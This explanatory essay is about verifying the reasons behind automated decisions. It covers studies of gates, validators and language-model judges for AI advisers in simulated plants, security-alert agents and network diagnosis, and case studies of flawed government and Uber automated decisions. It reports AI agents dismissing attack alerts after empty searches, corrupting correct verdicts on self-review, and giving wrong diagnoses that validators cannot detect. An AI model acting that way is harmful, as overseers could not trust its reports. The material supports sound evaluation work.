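A famous false indication in a control room came from a light that was working correctly. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open.

In its October 1979 report, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, described a control panel light which indicated that the electric power that opened a valve had gone off. The operators assumed from this that the valve had shut. But it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while the reactor lost cooling water, and part of the core melted.

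The temperature of the pipe downstream of the valve could have contradicted the light. The pipe was hot, and one emergency procedure gave a temperature of 200°F there as a sign of an open valve. But the operators had grown used to high readings. They told the Commission that the pipe usually ran hot because a valve had been leaking.

The facts supported the claim "the signal to close went out" but not the claim "the valve is closed". If a log stores both as "valve: closed", they can't be told apart later. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulator avoids this by storing the controller's request, the operator's or agent's request, the command after any protective override, and what the equipment actually did. When a fault limits the reactor's vent to 20% of its opening, the protective system can correctly command the vent to open fully, but the vent won't do so. In a real plant, what the equipment did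 has to be measured separately, for example by a position switch on the valve or by the flow through it.

### Gates for a language model's advice

Several groups have tested language models as advisers to plant operators or as substitutes for them. These models output a diagnosis, such as a change in feed composition, and a recommended action, such as reducing production. A good action doesn't prove the diagnosis right, so the two need separate tests.

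Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose five gates for each recommended action:

- **T0:** the record is complete and its references resolve.
- **T1:** the evidence is available, valid and consistent with the state of the plant.
- **T2:** the record addresses the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action.
- **T3:** the adviser has the authority for the action, and the action follows procedure.
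- **T4:** rules or a simulation predict acceptable physical consequences.

An action that fails any gate gets no score. Every other action is scored by a weighted average in which evidence has a weight of 0.15. Without the gates, a recommendation based on invalid evidence but perfect in every other respect would score 0.85 out of 1, which would look like a good result.

Misra and colleagues report the accuracy of the diagnosis separately. An adviser may correctly identify a loss of cooling but recommend an action that relies on a suspect flow meter. Or it may be wrong about the cause but sensibly ask somebody to verify the sensor before doing anything. The second recommendation can pass every gate, because T2 requires only enough understanding for the action taken, and a request to verify may need very little.

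ADMITBench includes rules for two simulated plants, and the paper reports no results for any model. Its scenarios label which sensors to trust, so T1 can reject a reading that carries a warning. The stuck sensor in the tank had no such label, so a plant would need something like the flow balance to find it before T1 could reject its readings.

### The gates in a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz, who also co-wrote ADMITBench, tested the gates on their simulated plant. They compared five ways of screening a language model's actions before carrying them out. One checked only whether the command was executable. Another had the same model judge its own proposal in a second call. A third simulated the next 30 minutes, and the last two used the gates with and without T4. Without any intervention, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant.

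| Model | No further check | Model as judge | Simulation | Gates T0–T3 | Gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding every five minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The figures are plant stops out of 20. Each scenario ran only once per combination, so differences of one or two stops mean little. The judge did not consistently help. GPT-5 nano in the first set-up and Llama both had more stops with the judge than without it.

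The gates made the largest difference for Llama, the smallest model. The difference may have come from the structured record a model has to fill in to pass them, and the specific feedback it receives when a record fails, rather than from the rejection of bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing when unchecked but started the spare pump when it had to complete the record. The gates also came with a planning step by a language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

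In this set-up, software assembles a ledger of measurements, alarms and equipment states, and each action must cite evidence from it. A language model's diagnosis counts as a hypothesis and can't serve as evidence, which stops the model from citing its own guess. This rule would suit any decision record. In a separate test, the gates blocked 12 of 20 proposals from an agent built to make inadmissible ones.

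Gates T0 to T3 don't predict what an action will do to the plant, and an action that looks relevant can do harm. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid was leaking. An unchecked agent lowered its target level, which drew out more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if the agent had done nothing.

### Valid actions and a wrong diagnosis

In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) let language models act on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a real chemical plant. Each time an alarm sounds, software gives the model a summary of the plant's condition. The model then chooses one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action from a restricted set that excludes direct control of the valves.

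A validator then runs static checks to confirm that the action is on the permitted list, stays within its range, and doesn't change a setting too far or too often. For changes to settings or control structure, it also simulates six hours with the action and six hours without it. It rejects an action that is predicted to cause a shutdown that doing nothing would avoid, make a shutdown happen noticeably sooner, or cut too far into the safety margins. With the strongest set-up, Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort, the plant stayed within its safety limits in all 39 runs, while the basic controls alone failed in 15.

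The validator never tests the diagnosis, and neither a valid action nor a good outcome is evidence that the stated diagnosis is correct. In the hardest scenario, the composition of the feed had changed, but Sonnet 5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve. Every action it took was valid, and the plant still shut down after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model identified the right cause and kept the plant running. A simple table of rules kept the plant within limits as often as the best model did, but identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs.

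Alhazmi reports that Sonnet 5 at high effort diagnosed all 15 dangerous runs correctly. However, the scoring is generous, because the model could give up to 12 diagnoses per run and only one had to name the right cause. The final diagnosis was consistently less accurate. An operator who reads one message mid-run can't tell whether its diagnosis is correct.

When Alhazmi removed the validator, Sonnet 5 again succeeded in all 39 runs. This supports his conclusion that the good decisions came from the model. It reveals little about how well the validator would stop bad ones, because there had been almost none to stop. In the original runs, the static checks rejected three actions, all at or barely beyond a limit, and the simulation rejected none. The validator was also active when another model, GLM-5.2, failed twice. Both times, a series of individually acceptable actions gradually drained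 or overfilled a vessel. The simulation didn't include the actual disturbance, so it could predict that an action was safe when it wasn't.

"Sensor fault" is one of the twelve possible diagnoses, but Alhazmi introduced no sensor faults. The summary includes balance checks like the one for the tank, and reports a gap when it exceeds two standard deviations of its recent variation. The study doesn't show whether a model would act correctly on such a gap. One result suggests that software should calculate the gap rather than leave the comparison to the model. When the summary listed the target for product quality next to the measured value, Sonnet 5 missed a large shortfall in three of nine runs. When the summary also gave the difference, the model corrected the quality in all nine.

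### What "unsupported" leaves out in a maintenance report

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that advises maintenance staff and takes no action itself. Software collects an evidence packet from repair records, meters and known ways the equipment fails. A language model then explains the machine's condition and makes recommendations. The researchers ran the system on about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites, and it classified a substantial share of them as "Not Enough Data".

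They measure its truthfulness by the *unsupported-claim rate*, the share of statements with no support in the packet. The rate was below 1% in every configuration. A second language model scores each statement from 1 to 3, and only those with a score of 1 count as unsupported. A statement that is partly supported but goes beyond the data scores 2, so it is not counted as unsupported.

The judge compares the statements with the packet, so it does not detect errors in the packet itself. In gauge readings, such as pressure or temperature, the software checks for unusual values and abrupt changes. It checks for long flat periods only in meters that count upwards, such as running hours. If the tank's level gauge froze at 60%, its usual value, neither gauge test would flag it. The model could then write "tank level stable", and the judge would have every reason to call it fully supported.

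Fixed rules provide a separate check on the overall category, such as "Normal" or "Needs Attention", but not on the explanation. Using repair records alone, the model chose the same category as the rules for 68% of assets, and for 89% when the researchers wrote the rules into the prompt.

The checks in these studies cover different parts of the advice:

| Study | Form | Safety limits | Stated diagnosis |
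|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | Gate T0 | Gate T4, with authority and procedure in T3 | T2 tests only whether it is good enough for the action |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, simulation | Test that the command is executable | 30-minute simulation | No check |
| Alhazmi | Permitted actions | Ranges and six-hour simulation | Comparison with the known fault, after the run |
| O'Donncha and colleagues | Fixed output format | None, because the system only advises | A judge compares it with the packet |

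None of them compares the diagnosis with new measurements from the plant before somebody acts on it. In Alhazmi's misdiagnosed run, for example, a test of the suspected valve could have shown that it was moving normally.

### Security alerts closed on an empty search

In computer security, a detection rule can correctly match a suspicious pattern that turns out to be harmless and normal for that network. The analyst, or the agent that replaces one, has to look at the surrounding activity and either close the alert or escalate it.

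*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five approaches, all using GPT-4.1, on a sample of 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario. The approaches missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts. An agent that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when it found some.

The published totals show that an empty search was little evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, with alerts counted separately for each approach. Of these, 211 (18.4%) belonged to the attack, compared with 18.0% of alerts in the whole sample. An alert dismissed after empty searches was therefore about as likely to be part of the attack as one picked at random.

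When agents were asked to review their own decisions, they introduced more errors than they fixed. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The researchers then designed a system in which one agent commits to a verdict and its evidence, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The system can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has completed a sufficiently thorough search.

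This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, or roughly 230, of which about 218 were real attacks. It may do less well elsewhere, because the researchers tested it on the same alerts whose failures had guided its design, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Still, the stricter requirement for closing an alert makes sense for any system where nobody rechecks closed cases.

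### A cause that raises no alarm

In a telephone or data network, one fault can set off dozens of alarms, and operators need to find the device that caused them. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) presents software that simulates these alarm storms on the layouts of real networks. Because the software creates each fault, it records the true cause of the alarms.

In the larger test, with 200 incidents, the most accurate method was a one-line rule that picks the device with the earliest critical alarm as the cause. It was right in 65.0% of incidents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 60.0% from the list of alarms and nearby connections, and 62.5% when it could also query a map of the network. Without the restriction to critical alarms, the rule was right in only 42.5% of incidents.

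All these methods failed when a site lost power. A site without power can't send alarms, so every alarm comes from equipment that still works, and the list of alarms doesn't include the true cause.

| Method | Correct in 12 power failures |
|---|---|
| Searches the network map for silent sites near the alarms | 12 |
| The same approach, using the order of the alarms as well | 10 |
| Ranks alarmed devices by their position in the network | 1 |
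| Earliest critical alarm | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with or without the map | 0 |

Giving the language model access to the map wasn't enough. In a smaller run of 40 incidents, it used 101 of its 263 queries to look for recent equipment changes and only 66 to explore the connections.

Suppose the one-line rule names a router as the cause of a fault because it raised the first critical alarm, at 02:14, but the actual cause was a power loss at the site next to it. The alarm exists, and its time and severity are correct. The reason is also faithful by both measures used for credit factors. If a checker keeps only the cited alarm, the rule still names the router, and if the checker removes that alarm, the rule names something else. But the diagnosis is wrong, and no test that uses only the alarm list can detect the error.

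To find the cause, the checker needs a list of the equipment that should be reporting and a record of when each device last did. A claim can then cite a device's silence as evidence. The same precaution would help with the stuck tank sensor, which also produces no alarm and leaves no decision record to check.

The contrast in the table comes from only 12 simulated failures. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also designed the two successful methods and the simulator, in which a site without power is always silent. A site whose batteries lasted long enough to send a final alarm would be easier to find. But silent causes weren't limited to power failures. In their smaller data set, the faulty equipment raised no alarm of its own in 20 of 70 faults.

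## What happened when records passed and the reasons were unsupported

Unlike researchers who test decision systems, public authorities and companies usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they can act on an unsupported reason for years before a court, an auditor or the people affected expose it.

### Refunds of tax that the claimants had not paid

Danish companies had to pay 27% of every dividend to the tax authority, SKAT. Under tax treaties, some foreign shareholders, such as American pension funds, owed less or nothing and could claim the difference back. Between August 2012 and July 2015, SKAT paid 4,170 refund claims, worth just under DKK 12.1 billion (about £1.4 billion), that it later challenged in London. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), Mr Justice Andrew Baker of the Commercial Court found that none of them was valid under Danish tax law.

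The claims came from *cum-ex* share trades, in which the two sides agree on the trade by the day the company declares its dividend but complete it only after the date that determines which shareholders receive it. In this case, the sellers didn't own the shares and never delivered any. Each buyer's custodian (a firm that holds investments for clients) credited the buyer with a payment in place of the dividend. No company had withheld tax from that payment, so the buyer had no Danish tax to reclaim.

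Each claim included a form, the custodian's note about the payment, a certificate of the client's tax status at home, a power of attorney and a cover letter. One SKAT employee, Sven Nielsen, processed well over 90% of the claims. He checked that the figures were consistent and the required documents were included, then entered the claim into a computer system for payment. By 2015, he was processing 70 to 80 claims a day, or about one every six minutes. The judge described him as a clerk doing a mechanical task with basic training from the mid-1980s, though Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the system largely automated.

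The custodian's note showed that the client had received a payment related to a dividend. A refund also required the client to have been the shareholder for tax purposes when the company declared the dividend, and to have borne Danish tax on it. The note proved neither, and SKAT knew that custodians issued similar notes to clients who might not be shareholders. The judge concluded that SKAT would have paid even if a note had stated outright that the client had received compensation instead of a dividend.

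Comparing the form with the note could therefore never have exposed these claims. They failed on rule sufficiency, because the facts in the documents were not enough for a refund. SKAT also checked the forms loosely. For 84 of the claims, the agents used an older form on which the Danish company was supposed to certify that it had deducted the tax. The examples shown at the trial lacked this certificate, but SKAT still paid the refunds.

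The totals for the whole refund scheme should have raised questions much earlier:

| Year | Claims | Paid (DKK million) | Average per claim (DKK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6,019 | 223 | 37,000 |
| 2011 | 7,129 | 310 | 43,000 |
| 2012 | 10,302 | 408 | 40,000 |
| 2013 | 12,765 | 1,476 | 116,000 |
| 2014 | 16,374 | 4,131 | 252,000 |

SKAT may have assigned claims and payments to years differently, so the averages are approximate. In the first half of 2015, it paid another DKK 6,350 million. The disputed claims for Carlsberg's 2015 dividend equalled 75% of the tax due on it. SKAT had received that tax from the company, so it could have compared the two totals without asking anyone for documents.

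SKAT had made a similar comparison before. In 2006, a French company called BT Opera claimed more than half of the tax on a dividend from the telephone company TDC. Leif Jeppesen, a legal director at SKAT, noted that another company owned 88.2% of TDC, which left at most 11.8% for BT Opera and everyone else. He wanted to see the purchase and sale documents. SKAT eventually received further documents and paid, although nobody at the trial could explain what the documents had shown. SKAT later simplified its form and dropped the company's certificate.

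Others at SKAT also knew about the weakness. In February 2012, Nielsen's immediate superior wrote, "I dare not quantify our losses" from unjustified claims. By September 2015, SKAT's internal auditors presumed the payments were fraudulent. A draft report that month recommended requiring claimants to declare that they were shareholders when the company distributed the dividend.

The missing declaration also mattered in court, because SKAT had to prove that specific false statements had misled it into paying. The judge found that the forms and custodians' notes did not make the statements SKAT alleged. Some cover letters may have implied that a company had withheld tax from the client's payment, but Nielsen ignored cover letters. SKAT lost because the alleged statements had no influence on its payments. The judge also called SKAT's controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", but carelessness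 alone would not have defeated the claim, since a victim of deceit can win even if it should have spotted the deception.

The judge accepted that an organisation can rely on a statement even if no employee thinks about it. Suppose an online form has a box for "I owned the shares on the dividend date", and software rejects anyone who leaves it blank. If the designers required the box because ticking it makes that statement, a false tick can mislead the organisation. SKAT argued that it had similarly designed its process to require the alleged statements, but it called no evidence about the design. The judge rejected the argument because other evidence showed that SKAT knew the forms and custodians' notes didn't make those statements. An organisation that automates decisions should therefore record what each required field is meant to establish.

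Danish courts have convicted several of the defendants on charges arising from these activities, and a New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million against some of the parties involved. The English judge could not treat those decisions as evidence. He found that some defendants had been dishonest in other ways, but not that they had committed the deceit SKAT alleged. According to Dechert, SKAT got permission to appeal in January 2026, and the hearing is due in March 2027.

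### A missing return flight

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, stopped child benefit for families who were entitled to it. Parents who move abroad generally lose the benefit, but many don't tell HMRC they have left. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office match a list of claimants against airline passenger records and return the names of those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

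The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the Home Office had warned HMRC not to determine residency from travel records alone. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records first and dropped 12% of the matches, mainly because the person still seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC stopped payments in the remaining 3,656 cases and later found 61% of them ineligible.

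Before the first full rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, because the experienced staff were not available in time and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The Home Office data also covered absences over the previous five years instead of the last 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The pilot's 61% was weak evidence about the new process, because it came from cases that had already passed the payroll check.

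By October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. As of April 2026, it had confirmed 59% of them (about 14,000) as eligible and 38% as ineligible, with the rest still open. The Detail's earlier article *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported more than 17,000 incorrect suspensions, but the audit's figure is more recent and comes from completed enquiries.

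Both percentages could be somewhat off. HMRC let many people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have accepted some who had moved away. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so the 38% may include eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up.

The travel records had two kinds of fault. Some were incomplete by design because they covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. So did people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through Ireland across the land border. For these families, "no record of a return flight" was true, but it didn't imply that they had left the country for good.

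Other records were wrong. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so someone who cancelled at the last minute could appear to have left. Some records belonged to the wrong person. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back for a five-day holiday in 2023. Two years later, HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return. Adding ferry and train records would have helped the family returning from France, but it would not have helped him because he came home by air.

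A checker could have found both faults by looking up people who had certainly returned to the UK. If the records showed no return for parents with continuous UK employment, a missing return record could not be proof of emigration. HMRC could make this comparison with its payroll data. When staff applied a simplified payroll check in the autumn, HMRC automatically restored 5,327 payments, or 22% of those it had stopped.

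HMRC instead left it to parents to prove where they lived. It gave them one month to provide return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary of their medical records. It sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC had expected the enquiries to be only a small administrative burden for eligible parents, but it stopped their benefit before they could answer.

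Parents' complaints exposed the problem. They had made more than 22,500 calls to HMRC about the rollout by February 2026. The National Audit Office found that weekly calls rose from 8% of open enquiries in late September to 19% in early November. HMRC had no specific targets for claimants' experience. It tracked complaints about child benefit as a whole, but these did not increase, because these parents were a tiny fraction of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit.

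HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, apologised, and offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants. An internal audit found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme and that staff had removed the payroll check without a formal risk assessment.

The travel records were still useful. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, and 38% is a high rate of ineligibility for a group selected from millions of mostly eligible families. A missing return flight can justify asking a parent a question without justifying stopping her payments, so whether a rule is sufficient depends on the action as well as the facts. HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with only 50 new cases a week. It put the payroll check first, added ferry and Channel Tunnel data, excluded Northern Ireland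 claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and gave parents a month to reply before it stopped any payment.

### Deposits counted as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to people with no income and no other grant. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, the government automatically checked bank accounts and government databases to verify applicants' income. Regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases treated the system's decision as final.

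One test for income was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. Suppose a woman with no income borrows R400 from her sister for bus fare to a job interview. The bank's record of the deposit is accurate, but it doesn't show that she has to pay the money back. A system that counts every deposit as income would refuse her. Rechecking the amount and date would only confirm the deposit, so a checker would need to know who sent the money and why.

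The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start of the programme to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated that 18.3 million people should qualify. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process. But people may also have found work or not applied, so the totals aren't enough to work out how many refusals were wrong. To estimate the error rate, somebody would have to check the actual incomes of a sample of refused applicants.

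Refused applicants could appeal only online, so people who had been unable to explain a deposit in the application had few other options. In July 2023, the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed. As of 24 August 2026, the case was awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

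### Fraud findings when nobody replied

From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS, the computer system of Michigan's unemployment agency, issued findings of fraud without an employee reviewing them. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to four times the amount.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over the system, claimants described how MiDAS could turn correct wage data into evidence of fraud. Employers report a worker's total pay for a three-month quarter. According to the claimants, MiDAS spread that total evenly over every week of the quarter, including weeks the person hadn't worked.

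Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the remaining seven. MiDAS would spread her pay over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, and find that she had concealed $500 in each of the seven weeks for which she claimed benefits. The quarterly total and the division are correct, but she earned nothing in those seven weeks. A payslip or the date she lost her job would make the error obvious.

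Fraud also requires intent, which wage records can't establish. The claimants said that MiDAS sent them a questionnaire and could record fraud automatically if they didn't respond in time. Many of the notices went to online accounts that people had stopped using after their benefits ended. MiDAS could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding that a person had lied, even though she may never have seen the questions.

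Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that about 93% were wrong. That rate does not cover fraud decisions that involved staff. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over how it made decisions about drivers and what it told them. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, describe the fine as the second-highest ever under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily if it flagged suspected fraud, and permanently if customers' ratings stayed too low. Either way, drivers lost their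 income from the platform.

The decision covers 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The fine came about six years after the complaint.

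Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions require safeguards. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the regulator found that no human had assessed Uber's deactivations and that the company had not been transparent enough. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

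Neither ground implies that the suspicions of fraud were false. An accurate flag can still lead to an unlawful suspension if the law required human involvement and there was none. The fine therefore isn't evidence of how often Uber's software was wrong, and a successful appeal wouldn't show that the software was right.

The lack of transparency still makes errors harder to find. A driver who learns only that software has flagged her for possible fraud can't check this against her own records, because she doesn't know which trip was flagged or what counts as suspicious. If the company told her that the software had flagged a trip on 3 May because her phone's location didn't match the route, she could look up the trip and perhaps explain the mismatch. As in the Austrian credit case, a general account of how the system works would not be enough.

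Similarly, a driver's low average rating can match the customers' scores exactly and still be a poor measure of her work, because passengers may have marked her down for traffic or high fares. Recomputing the average would only test its factual support. A human reviewer would have to read the comments or listen to the driver to judge whether the rating was fair.

### What the failures had in common

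Four of these cases involved a gap between the recorded facts and what had to be true for the decision to be right:

| Case | What the records could show | What had to be true | What could have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish refunds | A client received a payment related to a dividend | The client was the shareholder and had borne the tax | Purchase and delivery documents |
| UK child benefit | No return flight matched the claimant | The claimant no longer lived in the UK | Payroll, ferry and train records |
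| South African grant | Money entered the applicant's account | The applicant had an income | The source and purpose of the deposit |
| Michigan benefits | An employer paid a total over a quarter | The claimant earned money in the weeks she claimed for and hid it | Payslips, and evidence of intent |

Uber isn't in the table because the fine doesn't establish whether its drivers had done what the software suspected.

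Better comparison with the same records would have corrected few of these errors. It might have caught some misattributed flights in the UK, but most of the other records could have been accurate and the decisions still wrong. The authorities needed other data, some of which were easier to get than others. HMRC already held the payroll records and had used them in the pilot. SKAT had to ask for trading documents, but had done so in 2006. The applicant and the sender may be the only people who know what a deposit was for, so the South African government would have had to ask before it refused.

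Asking the person affected is reasonable if she is likely to have the answer. The authority still has to make sure the question reaches her, ask for something she can provide, and keep paying until she has had time to respond. Michigan failed to do the first and HMRC failed to do the other two, so neither could safely treat silence as an answer. SKAT, by contrast, asked claimants for too little, and when it sued them it had to prove what its own process had relied on.

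How soon an error comes to light depends heavily on who loses from it. British parents noticed within weeks that their money had stopped, and HMRC changed its process about two and a half months after the rollout began. In Denmark, the people who received the wrong payments had no reason to complain, and the disputed payments continued for nearly three years. An organisation that waits for complaints will miss errors in the claimant's favour. It will also miss errors affecting people who never learn of a decision or can't contest it, as happened to some claimants in Michigan.

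Human involvement did not prevent the errors in Denmark or the UK. Nielsen personally handled nearly all of the Danish claims. HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. They opened 5,240 enquiries in one October week.

The analysis in the *National Law Review* suggests that a reviewer would need enough information, and the authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. Nielsen had no information about the trades behind the claims, and it wasn't his job to consider whether a claimant was entitled to a refund. HMRC's temporary staff could look at a match, but without the payroll check they had little to compare it with. If Uber had employed someone to approve each deactivation after seeing only the software's flag, the drivers would have been no better protected when the flag was wrong.

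## Measuring the checker and acting on a failed check

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass a reason that the data don't support (a *false acceptance*) or flag a reason that the data do support (a *false rejection*). A bank needs to know how often the checker makes each mistake before it can decide how to respond to a flag.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a bank checks 10,000 decisions, and the data don't support the stated reason in 3% of them. The checker flags 85% of the unsupported reasons and 5% of the supported ones.

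| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported reasons | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Sound reasons | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 740 | 9,260 | 10,000 |

Only 255 of the checker's 740 flags (34%) are correct. It flags 85% of unsupported reasons and 5% of sound ones, but sound reasons are so much more common that they account for most of the flags. It also passes 45 unsupported reasons. Overall accuracy is a poor summary of these results because a checker that passed every reason would be right 97% of the time, compared with 94.7% for this one.

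The share of flags that are right depends on how common faults are, so a figure from a test with many faults won't hold in ordinary use. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) tested a checker for AutoML agents, which build machine-learning models automatically, in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*. They planted faults in 75 of 125 decisions. The checker caught 68 of the faults and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 sound decisions, so 93% of its flags were right. If only 3% of decisions had faults, as at the bank, a checker with the same error rates would catch 272 unsupported reasons and raise 970 false flags in 10,000 decisions, so only 22% of its flags would be right.

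### What a clean sample proves

The bank can measure the rates on its own decisions by having people label a random sample without seeing the checker's verdicts. The sample has to include decisions the checker passed, because staff will look at the flagged ones anyway.

Suppose they examine 300 of the 9,260 passes and find no unsupported reasons. If the true share of unsupported reasons among the passes is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

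*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the bank can say with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 1%. That still leaves room for 92 unsupported reasons among the passes. In the worked case there are 45, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 23% of the time.

A clean sample is even weaker evidence about the false acceptance rate. If the checker caught 255 unsupported reasons and passed another 92, its false acceptance rate was 27%. The bank would need a clean sample of nearly 3,000 passes to lower the bound on *p* to 0.1%.

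### Planting faults

Unsupported reasons are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. The bank can create more by taking records that people have confirmed and changing one thing in each, such as raising a count from three to five or linking to another customer's payments. To measure false rejections, it also needs changes that leave the reason true, such as listing the evidence in a different order.

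Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, used this method on their own "gates", which are programs that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task such as drafting a contract clause. They found and repaired 47 defects, after which the gates accepted none of 209 damaged files. But most of the damage consisted of emptying a file or filling it with meaningless text, and the same test files had guided the repairs. They then froze the gates and tested them on a new kind of damage, which removed each file's content but kept its structure. One data-processing agreement, for example, kept all its headings but had nothing under them. The gates accepted 14 of these 60 files (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

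A bank could make the same mistake by testing its checker only on planted wrong counts and repairing it until it catches them all. Zero misses would show that the checker catches wrong counts, but it might still accept payments from the wrong card. Each round of testing should therefore include a kind of fault that nobody used in the repairs.

Planted faults also need checking, to confirm that each edit made the file wrong. The new test at first seemed to show 21 false acceptances out of 67, but in seven of those cases the edit hadn't done so. For instance, one task required code without fixed waiting times, and the file still met that requirement after its code was deleted.

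In an earlier round, the gates returned "could not run" for 84 of 233 test files. Those files were not counted, and the false acceptance rate for the rest looked perfect. The gates should have rejected most of the 84, but 24 gates treated an empty or malformed file as a failure of the gate itself.

Designers may also be less aware of false rejections. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six defects by hand, four false acceptances and two false rejections. The gates' documentation disclosed three of the false acceptances but neither of the false rejections. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a plausible explanation is that people who write a check think about what it might miss and rarely about valid records it might reject.

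Requiring each record to pass a second checker as well can catch more unsupported reasons, but it can also reject more sound ones. Even if the second checker is poor, the pair can't accept anything the first one rejects. In the worked case, a second checker with the same error rates would leave at most 45 unsupported reasons undetected, but false flags could rise from 485 to as many as 970. If a record needs to pass only one of the two, the pair can accept more unsupported reasons but reject fewer sound ones.

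### Language models as judges

In a second experiment, Du and colleagues tested whether a judge could recognise faulty reasoning in 60 short passages. Their validator compared the passages with logs, settings and code. They also tried simple keyword rules and a language model without this procedure.

| Type of passage (12 of each) | Validator with evidence | Language model alone | Keyword rules |
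|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Invented fact | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Invented number | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Reason doesn't match the action | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct overall | 75.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |

Checking the evidence seems to have helped a lot, but the validator and the plain judge used different models (GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old), which may account for part of the difference. The overall percentage is also misleading, because 48 of the 60 passages were faulty. If only the verdict "valid" or "invalid" counts, a judge that rejected everything would score 80% and beat the validator. The separate rows are more useful. The validator did worst when the stated reason didn't match the action, getting only half of those cases right.

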